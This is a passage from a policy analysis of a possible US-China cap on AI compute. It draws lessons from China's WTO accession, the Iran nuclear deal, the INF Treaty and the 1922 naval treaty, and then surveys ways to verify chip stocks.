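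Robert Lighthizer, then the US trade representative, called this case the "most serious litigation matter" at the WTO, according to *The End of the WTO and the Last Case?* (Gao and Zhou, 2019). In June 2019 China asked the judges to suspend it. Press reports quoted trade officials as saying that a confidential draft ruling had gone badly for China, according to *China NME case suspended* (2019), a post on a trade law blog. China let the case lapse a year later, so the WTO never published a ruling on what the end of the fifteen years meant. The United States went on treating China as a non-market economy.

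The American side of the bargain has not lasted well either. The average US tariff on Chinese goods rose from about 2.7% in 2018 to 19% in 2023, and reached about 164% for a few weeks in 2025. The Congressional Research Service notes that tariffs on many goods rose above the rates China would face without normal trade status. China raised its own tariffs too. Washington has also blocked new appointments to the WTO's appeals body, which has been unable to hear cases since December 2019. Chinese negotiators would have good reason to ask how long a promise of chip relief would last, and to want many of the chips early.

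### What carries over to a compute cap

The domestic politics of a chip deal would partly resemble those of 1999. A Chinese leader who wanted a deal would have allies in the country's AI developers, who want American chips as exporters then wanted secure markets. Huawei has as much to fear from those chips as the telecommunications ministry had from foreign phone companies.

But Zhu wanted many of the WTO's obligations anyway, because they helped him reform state companies. Chinese leaders probably have no similar reason to want a one-sided compute cap. Officials who fear an AI disaster might welcome a limit on dangerous training runs, but they would want it to also cover American companies, whose models are more advanced.

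The WTO terms also left China's exports free to grow. In 2001 China was the world's sixth-largest exporter of goods, with about 4% of the total, and by 2009 it was the largest. Section 15 made some of its goods more expensive and section 16 allowed temporary limits on particular products, but nothing limited China's total exports, whereas a one-sided cap would limit its total compute. A closer trade equivalent would be a rule that fixed the value of Chinese exports while American exports grew freely, and Beijing would almost certainly have refused that in 2001. Compute, unlike goods such as bicycles, also matters for weapons and intelligence.

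China would also receive something different in a chip deal. In 2001 it had no substitute for the American market. Beijing is now trying to replace American chips with Chinese ones, so a promise to sell American chips would be worth less every year that Huawei improved.

Many of China's special obligations under its WTO protocol were permanent, but most of the special measures against its exports were due to expire while those exports grew. Under a one-sided cap, by contrast, China would get the chips at the start, when it needed them most, and the cap would constrain it only later, as its own factories grew. This would give China a growing reason to leave the deal.

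An end date would help, but one that suited Beijing would be unlikely to suit Washington. If the cap expired before Chinese factories could exceed it, the United States would have gained very little in return for the chips. If it lasted well beyond that point, it would become a lasting limit on China's chip industry rather than a temporary condition of entry. In trade, a compromise of twelve or fifteen years was possible, but AI changes so quickly that even five years might cover the whole period that matters to both governments.

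If negotiators could agree on an end date, they could learn how to write it from the argument over section 15. The whole clause should end on that date, and the text should specify what replaces it. A cap might state that on a set date the limit lapses, inspections stop and American licensing returns to a named set of rules. Any American statute carrying out the deal would need the same end date, or a reporting duty could last for decades, as the one enacted in 2000 has.

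The WTO's multilateral form would be harder to copy. A deal could include other countries that supply chips or chipmaking equipment, such as the Netherlands, Japan and South Korea, so that China would join a group with shared rules. But if China were the only member with a cap, Chinese critics would notice the one-sided terms, as they did in 1999. The Trump administration, wary of "global governance", would also be unlikely to let an international tribunal judge its chip licences.

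The protocol gave China a remedy it could use without going to court. If another country kept a section 16 restriction in place for more than two years, or three in some cases, China could withdraw trade concessions of about the same value. A cap could work similarly. If Washington failed to license some of the compute it had promised, China could exceed its limit by that amount. China could probably build only part of that compute itself, so the right would be more useful in later years, when its factories had grown.

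## What did the 2015 Iran nuclear deal show about one-sided limits?

Iran has already made the kind of trade that China would make under a one-sided cap. In the *Joint Comprehensive Plan of Action* (2015), Iran accepted numerical limits on its nuclear programme and let international inspectors check them, in return for other governments lifting economic sanctions. Iran negotiated the deal with the United States, Britain, France, Germany, Russia and China, none of which accepted limits on its own nuclear activities. China was therefore one of the countries that asked Iran for one-sided limits.

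### The limits

Natural uranium contains about 0.7% uranium-235, the form that sustains a chain reaction. Centrifuges raise that share by spinning uranium gas, a process called enrichment. Most nuclear power stations need 3% to 5%, while a bomb usually needs about 90%. The same centrifuges can produce both, so the deal's limits had to cover a programme that Iran called civilian.

| What the deal limited or monitored | Terms | Duration |
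|---|---|---|
| Centrifuges enriching uranium | 5,060 of Iran's oldest type, all at Natanz | 10 years |
| Level of enrichment | 3.67% | 15 years |
| Stock of enriched uranium | 300 kg | 15 years |
| Enrichment at Fordow, a plant inside a mountain | None | 15 years |
| Key centrifuge parts | Inspectors' surveillance | 20 years |
| Uranium ore concentrate | Inspectors' monitoring | 25 years |

The centrifuge limit resembles a compute stock cap, since it restricted how fast Iran could enrich uranium. The 3.67% limit is more like a training-run threshold, because it restricted what Iran could make no matter how long it took. The negotiators used both, and added the 300 kg limit because enriching uranium to 3.67% takes more than half the work of reaching 90%.

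The negotiators could also base the limits on a known danger. Physicists know roughly how much uranium a bomb needs, and the Obama administration calculated that the limits would lengthen the time Iran needed to produce that much from two or three months to about a year. Nobody can do the same calculation for compute. Proposed thresholds for training runs already differ by a factor of a thousand, and an American and a Chinese negotiator who both wanted to prevent a catastrophe could disagree by as much about where to set the limit.

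### Iran went first

Iran had to act before it got anything substantial. According to the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation's *Fact Sheet* (2016), it eliminated 98% of its enriched uranium and removed more than 13,000 centrifuges and the core of a reactor at Arak that could have made plutonium for weapons. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), the United Nations body that inspects nuclear sites, confirmed these steps on January 16, 2016, and sanctions relief began the same day.

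The European Union ended its restrictions on Iranian oil, banking, insurance and shipping, and the UN Security Council ended its sanctions too. The United States promised only to "cease the application" of its nuclear-related sanctions. The statutes remained law, and the administration would ask Congress to change them only after eight years, so a later president could restore American sanctions without a new law.

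Some of Iran's steps were also reversible. It stored the surplus centrifuges inside the country under IAEA seals instead of destroying them, and it kept the engineers who knew how to build more.

### Snapback

The deal included a procedure for restoring UN sanctions, known as "snapback". Normally the Security Council can impose sanctions only if nine of its fifteen members vote for them and none of the five permanent members vetoes them. Under that rule, Russia or China could have vetoed new sanctions on Iran, however badly it cheated.

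The UN Security Council's *Resolution 2231* (2015) got around this by having the Council vote on whether to *continue* the relief if a participant complained of "significant non-performance". Unless the Council voted to continue it within thirty days, the old sanctions would return. The United States, Britain or France could veto the continuation, so any one of them could bring the sanctions back alone. The whole process took about 65 days, including earlier stages in which a joint commission, foreign ministers and an advisory board could try to settle the dispute. Companies would not face retroactive penalties for contracts they had already signed.

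Iran had no equivalent. If it didn't get the promised relief, it could complain through the same early stages and then stop keeping its own commitments. It warned in the text of the deal that it would stop if sanctions returned.

### How the deal collapsed

In March 2018 the IAEA reported that Iran was keeping its commitments and that inspectors had visited every site they needed to see. On May 8 Trump withdrew the United States from the deal, which Congress had reviewed under a special law in 2015 but never approved. He objected to the deal's end dates, which he called "totally unacceptable". He did not accuse Iran of breaking the terms, according to UN News' *Iran deal represents 'significant verification gain'* (2018). On May 9 the IAEA's director confirmed that Iran was still complying.

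Iran kept to the limits for about another year. France, Germany and Britain (the E3) say in their *Joint Statement by the Foreign Ministers* (2025) that Iran stopped carrying out its commitments in May 2019. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Iran and Nuclear Weapons Production*, IAEA inspectors found Iran over the limits from July 2019, and in February 2021 Iran ended the extra monitoring that the deal had required. Talks to revive the deal failed in 2022, when Iran, according to the E3, refused two compromise proposals.

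The United States tried to trigger snapback in August 2020, arguing that the resolution still listed it as a participant, but the attempt failed, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Iran's Nuclear Program and 2025 UN Sanctions Reimposition* (2026). The E3 succeeded five years later, starting the process on August 28, 2025, two months after Israel and the United States had bombed Iran's nuclear sites. On September 19 the Council voted nine to four against keeping the sanctions relief, with two abstentions. The sanctions returned on September 27, three weeks before the resolution was due to expire. In a statement the next day, the E3 (2025) said Iran held 48 times as much enriched uranium as the deal allowed.

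Iran's Foreign Ministry (2025), in a *Statement* on the same day, called the move illegal. China had voted to keep the sanctions relief. Its delegate blamed the American withdrawal and said Washington had "left Iran with no choice but to scale back its compliance", according to the United Nations' *Security Council Fails to Adopt Resolution that Would Continue Iran Sanctions Relief*. China has therefore publicly taken the position that a country may exceed its limits if the promised relief disappears. American negotiators should expect it to claim the same right.

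The position in late 2026 is much worse than before the deal. The United States and Israel attacked Iran again on February 28, and Iran closed the Strait of Hormuz, a major route for the world's oil. A June memorandum called for Iran to at least dilute its enriched uranium and for the United States to waive sanctions without permanently ending them, according to AP's *US officials say Iran deal calls for diluting uranium at minimum* (2026). It expired in August before the planned talks began (MercoPress, *The Washington-Tehran memorandum expires without talks ever having opened*, 2026). On November 12, Trump said the United States did not need a deal (Arms Control Association, *Trump Casts Doubt on Iran Talks*, 2026). Inspectors have not entered the bombed sites since June 2025, and Iran has not told them what happened to its highly enriched uranium (Murphy, *West presses Iran at IAEA to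 let inspections resume at bombed nuclear sites*, 2026).

The one-sided limits worked while Iran received the sanctions relief it had been promised, and for a year afterward. Their one-sidedness does not seem to have directly caused the collapse. Trump left because the limits would expire, and Iran breached them because it had lost the relief. But because the United States had no limits of its own, it could stop complying only by reimposing sanctions. Iran could respond only by breaking its limits, which later gave the E3 grounds for snapback.

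A mutual deal might not have lasted longer. Leaving a mutual compute cap would free American companies to build, which gives a president an extra reason to leave. But it would also free China to build, and a president might hesitate if the cap had been holding back Huawei.

### Why Iran accepted limits that nobody else shared

Sanctions had hurt Iran badly. Its oil exports fell by about half between 2011 and 2013, and foreign banks and insurers avoided the country. The deal's sanctions relief covered most of Iran's foreign trade and finance, including oil and gas, banking, shipping, gold, metals, car parts and passenger aircraft. Chip relief for China would cover only one product, though an important one.

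Iran also already had legal duties that China and the other four recognised nuclear powers at the talks did not share. It had joined the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty as a state without nuclear weapons, promising never to acquire them and to accept inspections. This inequality dated from 1968, and Iran had accepted it long before the talks.

Security Council resolutions passed between 2006 and 2010 had also ordered Iran to suspend enrichment altogether, as Kerr (2022) describes in *Iran's Nuclear Program*. Iran had ignored that legal limit of zero. The new limit of 5,060 centrifuges was a gain for Iran, and one it could accept.

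Iranian leaders had long demanded recognition of a right to enrich uranium, and they got most of it. The *Text of the Joint Plan of Action*, the 2013 interim deal published by the Arms Control Association, already foresaw a "mutually defined enrichment programme". The 2015 deal accepted that programme and affirmed a "right to nuclear energy for peaceful purposes", but the other governments did not state anywhere in it that Iran had a legal right to enrich. They also promised that Iran would eventually be treated like any other non-nuclear member of the Non-Proliferation Treaty, which was a respectable status to return to because more than 180 countries have it.

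### A stronger target

None of this gives China much reason to accept a similar deal. No treaty limits any country's compute, and no UN resolution has ordered China to stop building data centers. China can legally own as many chips as it can make or buy, so any cap would take away a right it has now. Iran could also expect to become an ordinary member of an existing treaty, but it is unclear what status China would have when a one-sided cap ended. Beijing would probably want the access to chips that American allies have, which Washington would find very hard to promise.

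The UN could not enforce a compute cap. The Iran deal's snapback provision avoided a veto only because it restored sanctions the Security Council had already passed, with China's vote. The UN has no earlier sanctions on Chinese compute to restore, and China would veto new ones. The penalty for cheating would have to come from the United States and the countries that make chips and chipmaking equipment. Washington can restore its own export controls in days, without a UN vote, but it would have to persuade the Netherlands, Japan and others to follow.

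Threats would also work less well against China. Israel and the United States could bomb Iran's enrichment plants, and American presidents had hinted at this for years before the deal. No sane president would bomb Chinese data centers, because China has nuclear weapons that can reach American cities. China can also retaliate economically, and it has that leverage before negotiations begin. In 2025 its rare-earth controls helped it win a suspension of the Affiliates Rule within weeks. Iran gained comparable leverage only when it closed the Strait of Hormuz during a war. The closure did enough damage that Vice President JD Vance blamed the war for the Republicans' losses in the midterm elections.

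A stronger target than Iran can ask for more relief, lighter limits, or limits on the other side too. The one-sided caps that Americans might offer China are already lighter than Iran's terms. They would let China's stock of compute grow, perhaps to double its present size, whereas Iran had to remove about two-thirds of its centrifuges. But compute does far more for China's economy than centrifuges did for Iran's, so even a cap that looks generous could hurt China more than a severe cap on enrichment hurt Iran.

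The Iran deal also gives Chinese diplomats an easy reply to anyone who says that China once asked Iran to accept one-sided limits. All seven governments agreed in 2015 that the deal's provisions "should not be considered as setting precedents for any other state". They were thinking of nuclear programmes, so this doesn't strictly apply to chips.

### Relief that Washington cannot take back

In 2016 Iran made its major concessions first, and the United States gave sanctions relief that it could withdraw. A chips-for-caps deal would tend to put the risk on the United States instead, because China would keep any chips already delivered, whereas Iran would lose oil buyers within months if Washington restored sanctions.

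Some kinds of relief from chip controls are easier to withdraw than others. Remote access is the closest equivalent to a sanctions waiver, because an American company can cut off a Chinese customer the same day. The November rule on data centers in third countries therefore restricted the safest relief Washington could offer. Washington can also put a Chinese company back on the Entity List after removing it, but that affects only future purchases. Delivered chips are the hardest to take back, although they lose value as newer ones appear.

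The Iran deal gives Chinese negotiators another reason to want the chips early. It allowed sales of passenger aircraft, and Iran's national airline ordered 100 from Airbus and 80 from Boeing. Airbus had delivered three and Boeing none when Washington withdrew its permission in 2018.

As a compromise, the US could deliver chips in instalments, each after a successful inspection, just as Iran received sanctions relief after the IAEA's report. Washington would then reward only compliance it had already verified. But because a one-sided cap would barely constrain China at first, the early instalments would reward it for obeying a rule it could not yet break, whereas Iran had to give something up from the first day.

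In exchange for chips it could not take back, Washington could ask China to declare all its existing chips and data centers, and to allow inspections to confirm the declaration, before the first delivery. China could not take that information back if it left the deal, but the information would go out of date. In November the United States and the E3 complained that the IAEA had lost track of Iran's highly enriched uranium for a year and a half, and chips are easier to move than uranium.

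## What did the INF Treaty show about equal rules with unequal burdens?

Iran accepted limits that the other negotiating parties did not share. The Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty, which Ronald Reagan and Mikhail Gorbachev signed on December 8, 1987, set the same rule for the United States and the Soviet Union, but the Soviet Union had to destroy more than twice as many missiles.

### The rule and its cost

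The *Intermediate Range Nuclear Forces Treaty* (U.S. Department of State, 1987) banned nuclear and conventional ground-launched missiles with ranges of 500 to 5,500 kilometres. Each country had to destroy its existing missiles and their launchers, and never build or flight-test such missiles again. They had eighteen months to destroy the shorter-range missiles and three years to destroy the rest. The National Security Archive (2019), a research institute that publishes declassified documents, gives the final totals.

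| Missiles destroyed | Soviet Union | United States |
|---|---|---|
| Intermediate-range (1,000–5,500 km) | 889 | 677 |
| Shorter-range (500–1,000 km) | 957 | 169 |
| Total | 1,846 | 846 |

The gap in warheads was even wider than the gap in missiles, because the main Soviet missile, the SS-20, carried three warheads and each American missile carried one. Most of the gap in missiles came from the shorter-range group. The Soviet Union had 387 shorter-range missiles deployed when the two leaders signed, while the United States had none deployed and 170 old ones in storage.

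The treaty's cost to each side depended on which missiles it covered. It left out missiles launched from ships and aircraft, which the United States had in large numbers, and those with ranges below 500 kilometres. Soviet officials gave the range of the Oka, one of their newest missiles, as 400 kilometres, the furthest they had tested it, but Gorbachev agreed to scrap all 239 anyway. According to Savranskaya and Blanton, in *The Nuclear Abolition Package of 1986 and the Soviet Road to INF*, internal Soviet papers put the range of a modified version at up to 600 kilometres. The officials who drafted those papers wanted to keep that from the Americans and lower the treaty's minimum range to 400 kilometres, which would also have covered a planned American missile, but the minimum stayed at 500.

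### Why Moscow agreed

Moscow had turned down nearly the same deal in 1981. The Soviet Union had begun deploying SS-20s in 1976, and in 1979 NATO decided to deploy 572 American missiles in Western Europe from the end of 1983. Reagan offered to cancel them if Moscow scrapped all its intermediate-range missiles. The United States would have given up missiles it had not yet deployed in exchange for Soviet missiles already in the field. Soviet negotiators instead proposed a ceiling of 300 missiles and aircraft for each side, counting British and French weapons towards the Western total. They walked out of the talks in November 1983, and the American missiles arrived as planned.

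Those missiles changed what Moscow stood to gain. Soviet leaders most feared the Pershing II, which they believed could reach Moscow from West Germany in about five minutes. "It was like holding a gun to our head," Gorbachev said in *Q&A*, a *Moscow Times* interview (Lifflander, 2012). American specialists thought the missile had a shorter range and was less accurate, but the Soviets never believed them. The SS-20 could hit Europe, most of Asia and Alaska, but not the rest of the United States. Moscow therefore gave up missiles that mainly threatened American allies, and in return the United States removed missiles that Moscow thought could destroy the Soviet leadership. The exchange was much less lopsided in what each government feared than in the number of missiles.

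Gorbachev also wanted a larger treaty that would halve both countries' long-range nuclear weapons, and he hoped to agree on it before Reagan left office. He thought the arms race was ruining the Soviet economy. His adviser Alexander Yakovlev argued in February 1987 that the larger treaty would be possible only if Gorbachev first signed a separate agreement on the missiles in Europe. When Gorbachev raised the imbalance with the Politburo in July, he justified it by saying the aim was to "clear Europe from nuclear weapons". The two countries did not sign the larger treaty until 1991, after Reagan had left office.

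American negotiators had insisted from the start on equal limits and equal rights, as the Senate had asked them to do in arms treaties since 1972. In April 1987 Secretary of State George Shultz applied this to the shorter-range missiles. If Moscow kept any, the United States would have the right to build the same number, although it had none deployed. Gorbachev argued against this but accepted the principle. Each missile he kept would then have entitled the Americans to put one near Soviet territory, so zero was probably the best number he could get.

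The treaty's equal wording did not satisfy everyone in Moscow. Soviet officials thought it unfair to give up their missiles in Asia, where the United States had none, according to ADST's *The INF Treaty, Part II* (2016), part of an American collection of diplomats' recollections. The Los Angeles Times' *Gorbachev Yields on Mid-Range Missiles* reported that Gorbachev dropped his demand to keep 100 warheads there only in July 1987. The loss of the Oka missile angered the army most. Gorbachev had kept his chief military adviser, Marshal Sergei Akhromeyev, out of the meeting where he conceded it, and Defence Minister Sergei Sokolov called the decision a "state crime". A few weeks later a West German teenager landed a small plane beside Red Square, and Gorbachev used the embarrassment to replace Sokolov. Officers who kept objecting were threatened with party discipline.

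Savranskaya and Blanton call the INF Treaty a "hugely unequal agreement" that Soviet leaders still saw as in their interest. Reaching it required a leader who could silence the people who lost most. An American president who agreed to an equal compute rule could not silence the companies it hurt, because they could go to Congress and the courts.

The INF Treaty gives some support to people who want Washington to press China before bargaining. Moscow refused the deal before the American missiles arrived and accepted it afterwards. But the missiles were not the only cause. The Soviet ambassador to Washington, Anatoly Dobrynin, thought Reagan's belligerence had backfired by hardening Soviet positions, and the breakthrough came only under a new Soviet leader who had his own reasons to end the arms race. The United States also gave up the source of the pressure by destroying every Pershing II.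 Chris McGuire's recommendation to tighten chip controls and keep them whatever China signs includes no such concession.

### Inspectors in both directions

The treaty gave each country the right to inspect the other on an unprecedented scale. The two governments exchanged lists of every missile, launcher and base, with maps, and updated them every six months. Inspectors first checked the lists against what they found at the sites. After that, each country could make 20 short-notice visits a year to listed sites for three years, then 15 a year for five years and 10 a year for another five, 185 in all. According to the Federation of American Scientists, American inspectors watched the destruction of the 1,846 Soviet missiles and Soviet inspectors watched the destruction of the 846 American ones. Inspectors also worked in the European countries where the missiles had been based.

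Each side could also keep inspectors permanently at the gates of one factory. The Americans chose Votkinsk, a Russian plant west of the Urals that still made a long-range missile the treaty allowed. One stage of that missile looked like a stage of a banned one, so inspectors had to check what left the plant.

The United States had no such factory, so Soviet inspectors monitored a plant in Magna, Utah, that had formerly made rocket motors for the Pershing. They can't have learned much there. Gorbachev recalled that he had insisted on this arrangement because he would accept control only "strictly on the basis of reciprocity", and that the Americans agreed "eventually". Under the treaty, both countries would lose the right to monitor the other's plant if, after the first two years, neither assembled missiles of the kind made at Votkinsk for a year.

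Opening Magna to inspection burdened the United States very little, and it meant the inspections at Votkinsk could be described as mutual. The Americans found reciprocity harder to accept when it applied to weapons they were still using. In talks on long-range weapons at the same summit, Akhromeyev offered inspections to count the bombs on each bomber, and the American negotiator Paul Nitze answered, "We cannot agree to that."

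### How the treaty ended, and why China stayed outside it

The treaty had no end date, but either country could leave with six months' notice if it decided that "extraordinary events" had put its supreme interests at risk. The right to inspect ended in May 2001, after thirteen years, although both countries kept watching by satellite.

In July 2014 the United States accused Russia of having tested a banned cruise missile, later identified as the 9M729. By 2017 American officials were saying that Russia had deployed it. Russia denied breaking the treaty and accused the United States of violations (Arms Control Association, *The Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty at a Glance*, 2019). Dan Coats, then the director of national intelligence, said he thought Russia had first tested the missile beyond 500 kilometres from a fixed launcher, which the treaty allowed for a missile meant for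 ships or aircraft, and then tested it at less than 500 kilometres from a mobile launcher. Each test was legal, but together they gave Russia a mobile missile with a banned range. A developer who splits one large training run into several smaller ones, each below a threshold, would be doing something similar.

Trump announced in October 2018 that he would end the INF Treaty, and the United States left on August 2, 2019. He cited Russia's violations and China, which had never been a member and was free to build the missiles the treaty banned. Russia had complained since the mid-2000s that its neighbours had the same freedom. Neither government seems to have left because the cuts agreed in 1987 were unequal. A rule that bound only two countries had become less attractive as a third one armed. The two parties to a compute cap might one day make the same complaint about data centers in other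 countries.

China's reaction to the treaty's end is more useful for thinking about a compute cap than the quarrel between the two members. Four days after the United States withdrew, Fu Cong, the Foreign Ministry's head of arms control, said that China deeply regretted the withdrawal but had "no interest" in joining three-way talks on nuclear cuts. A journalist put to him the American claim that 80% to 90% of China's missiles fell within the treaty's range. By that figure, joining on the same terms would have required China to destroy most of its missiles, while the United States would have given up nothing it then had, because it had destroyed its own ground-launched missiles in that range by 1991. According to the Chinese Foreign Ministry's *Briefing by Mr. FU Cong* (2019), Fu answered that most of China's missiles in that range could not reach the American mainland, and that the United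 States was far ahead in missiles launched from ships and aircraft, which the treaty did not cover.

Beijing still holds the same position on nuclear weapons. In October 2026, ministry spokeswoman Mao Ning said it would be unfair to expect China to take on the same obligations as the United States and Russia. Vesti.az (2026), the news site that reported her remarks, estimates that in January China had about 620 warheads, the United States 5,042 and Russia 5,420. A Chinese white paper of November 2025 gives the two largest nuclear powers a "special and primary" responsibility to cut first, according to the Arms Control Association's *Beijing Fills Missile Silos, Claims Continuity*. The headline of the association's *China, Russia, U.S. to Discuss Nuclear Risk Reduction* (2026) indicates that China will nevertheless talk about avoiding accidents. China's approach to AI in 2026 has been much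 the same, with a dialogue and an incident channel but no limits.

The United States has about eight times as many warheads as China, which is close to its estimated lead in compute. If China reasoned about chips as it does about warheads, it would expect the United States to accept a limit first and would object to any cap that held China to a low number. A cap that at first bound only the largest users of compute would fit this principle quite well.

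### A ratio that everyone could read

Unlike the INF Treaty, the Washington Naval Treaty of February 1922 set unequal limits in its text. The United States and Britain each accepted a limit of 525,000 tons of battleships and battlecruisers, and Japan accepted 315,000, a ratio of 5:5:3. France and Italy accepted 175,000 tons each.

Japan had asked for seven tons for every ten American tons and got six. Its main reason to settle was the cost of a naval race. Navy Minister Katō Tomosaburō, who led its delegation, also saw that the Americans would have to shrink their own fleet, according to The National WWII Museum's *The Washington Naval Conference of 1921-22*. In return for Japan accepting the lower ratio, the United States and Britain agreed not to build new fortifications on most of their islands in the western Pacific, which made it much harder for them to fight near Japan.

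Some Japanese officers thought the ratio favored their country. Yamamoto Isoroku, who later planned the attack on Pearl Harbor, had served at the embassy in Washington and seen American factories. According to the encyclopedia article *Washington Naval Treaty*, he argued for staying in the treaty because the United States could outbuild Japan by far more than five to three. He expected the gap to grow if there were no limit.

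Many other officers saw the ratio as an insult. The quarrel became violent after a second treaty, signed in London in 1930, extended limits to cruisers and other ships. The navy's general staff accused the government of overriding the emperor's command of the armed forces, and a nationalist shot the prime minister, Hamaguchi Osachi, who died the next year. In 1934 Japan demanded a common upper limit for the three largest navies, and the Americans and British refused. According to the UK Parliament treaty record, Japan gave notice on December 29 of that year that it would leave at the end of 1936. Its delegates walked out of the last naval conference on January 15, 1936.

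The American government had little to offer except regret. In the U.S. Department of State's *Statement by the Secretary of State* (1934), Cordell Hull said the treaties had promoted the interests of all who signed them. The U.S. Naval Institute writes that leaders in Washington and London were confident they could win a naval race, and the *Los Angeles Times* welcomed one. Yamamoto had been right about American factories, and in 1940 Congress voted to enlarge the US Navy by about 70%.

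Japan had other reasons besides the ratio for leaving the 1922 treaty. Its army had seized Manchuria in 1931, it had quit the League of Nations, and a government on that course might have dropped an equal treaty too. The INF Treaty's equal wording didn't stop Russia from cheating either. But the ratio gave Japanese opponents of the treaty a simple grievance that any newspaper reader could understand, while opponents of the INF Treaty in Moscow had to argue about the range of the Oka missile. A ratio cap on compute would have the same problem as the 1922 treaty. A Chinese official could make Yamamoto's case for a 5:1 cap, which is better for China than the present 10:1, and might still lose the argument to an opponent who only cited the ratio.

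### Which way would an equal compute rule lean?

An equal rule places a heavier burden on the side that has more of what it limits. Under the 1987 INF Treaty, that side was the Soviet Union. A training-run threshold would place the heavier burden on the United States, because American companies train the largest models.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that an American company plans a training run of 10²⁷ FLOP, the largest planned Chinese run is 10²⁶, and both governments agree to cap runs at 10²⁶. The American company would have to cut its plan by 90%, while the Chinese company would change nothing. A cap of 10²⁴ would cut the American run by 99.9% and a run the size of DeepSeek's V3 by two-thirds. American companies would keep their larger stocks of chips, so their total loss would be smaller than these percentages suggest. But they would lose most of their advantage in training runs, the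 only activity the rule limits.

Under a common threshold, Washington would be in roughly the position Moscow was in in 1981, when the United States offered to give up missiles it had not yet deployed. China would be promising not to train models larger than any it had trained so far. Soviet leaders refused that kind of offer, then accepted it six years later, when the American missiles were in place. By the same logic, an American president might agree to a common threshold only after Chinese developers had come close enough to be frightening. McGuire expects the opposite, that a wide American lead will produce a deal.

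The comparison fails if the president fears American models as well as Chinese ones. Gorbachev gave up Soviet missiles partly because he thought a nuclear war would destroy his country whoever started it. A president who thought the same of a very large training run would also gain something from the cap on American compute.

Equal wording could just as easily favour Washington. The two governments could agree, for instance, that neither country's developers may distil the other country's models. This would mainly restrict Chinese companies, which do most of the distilling that American officials complain about. A ban on releasing the weights of very capable models would also fall mainly on Chinese developers, who release more of them. Chinese diplomats would see this at once, as Fu did with the missiles.

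Negotiators could pair a training-run threshold, which would burden American companies more, with a ban on distillation, which would burden Chinese companies more. The same rules would apply to both countries, and the burdens would partly offset each other. Linking issues has risks, though. At the Reykjavik summit of October 1986, the Soviets would accept cuts in intermediate-range missiles only as part of a package that also covered long-range weapons and Reagan's planned missile defences. The Americans refused to link them, and the INF Treaty became possible only when Gorbachev agreed four months later to negotiate on intermediate-range missiles separately.

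## Who would inspect whom?

American and Soviet inspectors under the INF Treaty had to find missiles and watch crews destroy them. Inspectors under a compute cap would have to find chips that stay in use. If the cap limited training runs, they would also have to know what the chips were computing, which they couldn't tell by looking at the chips.

### What has to be checked

To check a stock cap, inspectors need to know how many chips a country has, how powerful they are, and where they are. For a training-run threshold, they also need to know what the chips are used for. Koopmanschap and Barten divide the work into finding existing chips, tracking new ones, and monitoring the ones inspectors know about. They expect finding existing chips to be the hardest part.

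Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI hardware using public sources, traced 15.7 million of the world's roughly 20.2 million advanced AI chips to the company that owns them. It attributed another 1.1 million to China without naming the owners, and 3.4 million to a mixture of smaller companies and unknown owners. It could place only 15% of the total in a particular building. Governments would do better, because intelligence agencies have more than public sources and a deal would require each capped country to declare its chips. Inspectors would still have to test those declarations.

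Researchers have proposed many ways to do this, and the table lists the main ones. The readiness ratings come from *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, except the last, which comes from *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025), a working paper from the research organisation RAND. "Near-term" means a method needs engineering but no basic research.

| Method | What it can establish | Readiness |
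|---|---|---|
| On-site counts | Which chips are in a building that day | Usable now |
| Chip registry | Who should have each chip | Near-term |
| Monitoring chip factories | How many new chips join the stock | Partly usable now |
| Location checks | Roughly where a working chip is | Near-term |
| Power measurement | Roughly how much computing a site does | Usable now |
| Metering on the chip | How much compute went into a run | Needs research |
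| Interviews and whistleblowers | What employees know | Usable now |

Most methods for counting chips are ready or nearly ready, but the best methods for checking how chips are used are not. A stock cap would therefore be much easier to verify in 2027 than a training-run threshold.

### Counting chips

Avellar and Grunewald (2026), in *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports*, describe how an on-site count would work for chips sold under American licences. The owner sends an inventory with serial numbers and a floor plan. Inspectors then visit, check the serial numbers of a random sample, and test that the machines work. Avellar and Grunewald rate this method highly effective but intrusive and expensive.

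With random sampling, inspectors need to check only a small fraction of the chips. If a data center declares 10,000 chips and 500 are missing, an inspector who looks for 60 chips chosen at random from the inventory has about a 95% chance of finding at least one missing. If only 100 are missing, reaching the same chance takes about 300 checks. Under a cap, the worry is extra chips, so inspectors would also have to choose chips at random in the building and look them up in the inventory, and the same arithmetic applies to those checks.

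A chip count is accurate only for the day of the visit. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* suggests that inspectors install cameras after the first count to confirm that the declared chips stay in the building. Counts and cameras could start immediately if a government granted access. The IAEA already monitors nuclear material with cameras in containers designed to reveal tampering. However, Beijing might find a permanent foreign camera in a data center harder to accept than an annual visit.

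A registry would list each chip from the factory to the scrapyard, much as the IAEA keeps accounts of uranium. Avellar and Grunewald propose using one for spot checks by mail. An official would pick a serial number and give the owner 24 to 48 hours to ship that chip to the nearest American embassy or consulate. This should not disrupt a data center much, since operators already replace faulty chips, at a rate of 0.45% a year in one study of about 1,000 Nvidia chips. Avellar and Grunewald intend these checks for countries such as Singapore and Malaysia. A Chinese company might object to sending its chips to the American embassy in Beijing, so a neutral office could receive them instead.

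Inspectors could also count chips as factories make them. Koopmanschap and Barten think this is feasible because few companies are involved. Taiwan's TSMC makes nearly all the most advanced processors, three companies make the special memory that AI chips need, and only the Dutch company ASML makes the most advanced lithography machines, which print the circuits. But China's own AI chips come from Chinese factories, mainly SMIC's, so counting them would require inspectors there too. The Americans who watched the gates at Votkinsk did something similar, though missile stages are easier to spot than boxes of chips.

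Location checks are the least intrusive method. A server in a known place sends a message to a chip, which replies using a secret key that identifies it. No signal travels faster than light, which covers 300 kilometres in a thousandth of a second, so if the reply arrives within two thousandths of a second, the chip must be within 300 kilometres of the server. Avellar and Grunewald estimate that the software would cost under $1 million and the servers between $2.5 million and $12.5 million a year, which is tiny next to Nvidia's profits. Developers have tried a basic version on the H100, and Nvidia is building its own for its Blackwell chips. The Chip Security Act, which would require such checks, passed the House Foreign Affairs Committee unanimously in March 2026.

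Inspectors can learn nothing from the method about a chip in a warehouse or on a ship, because the chip has to be running and connected to reply.

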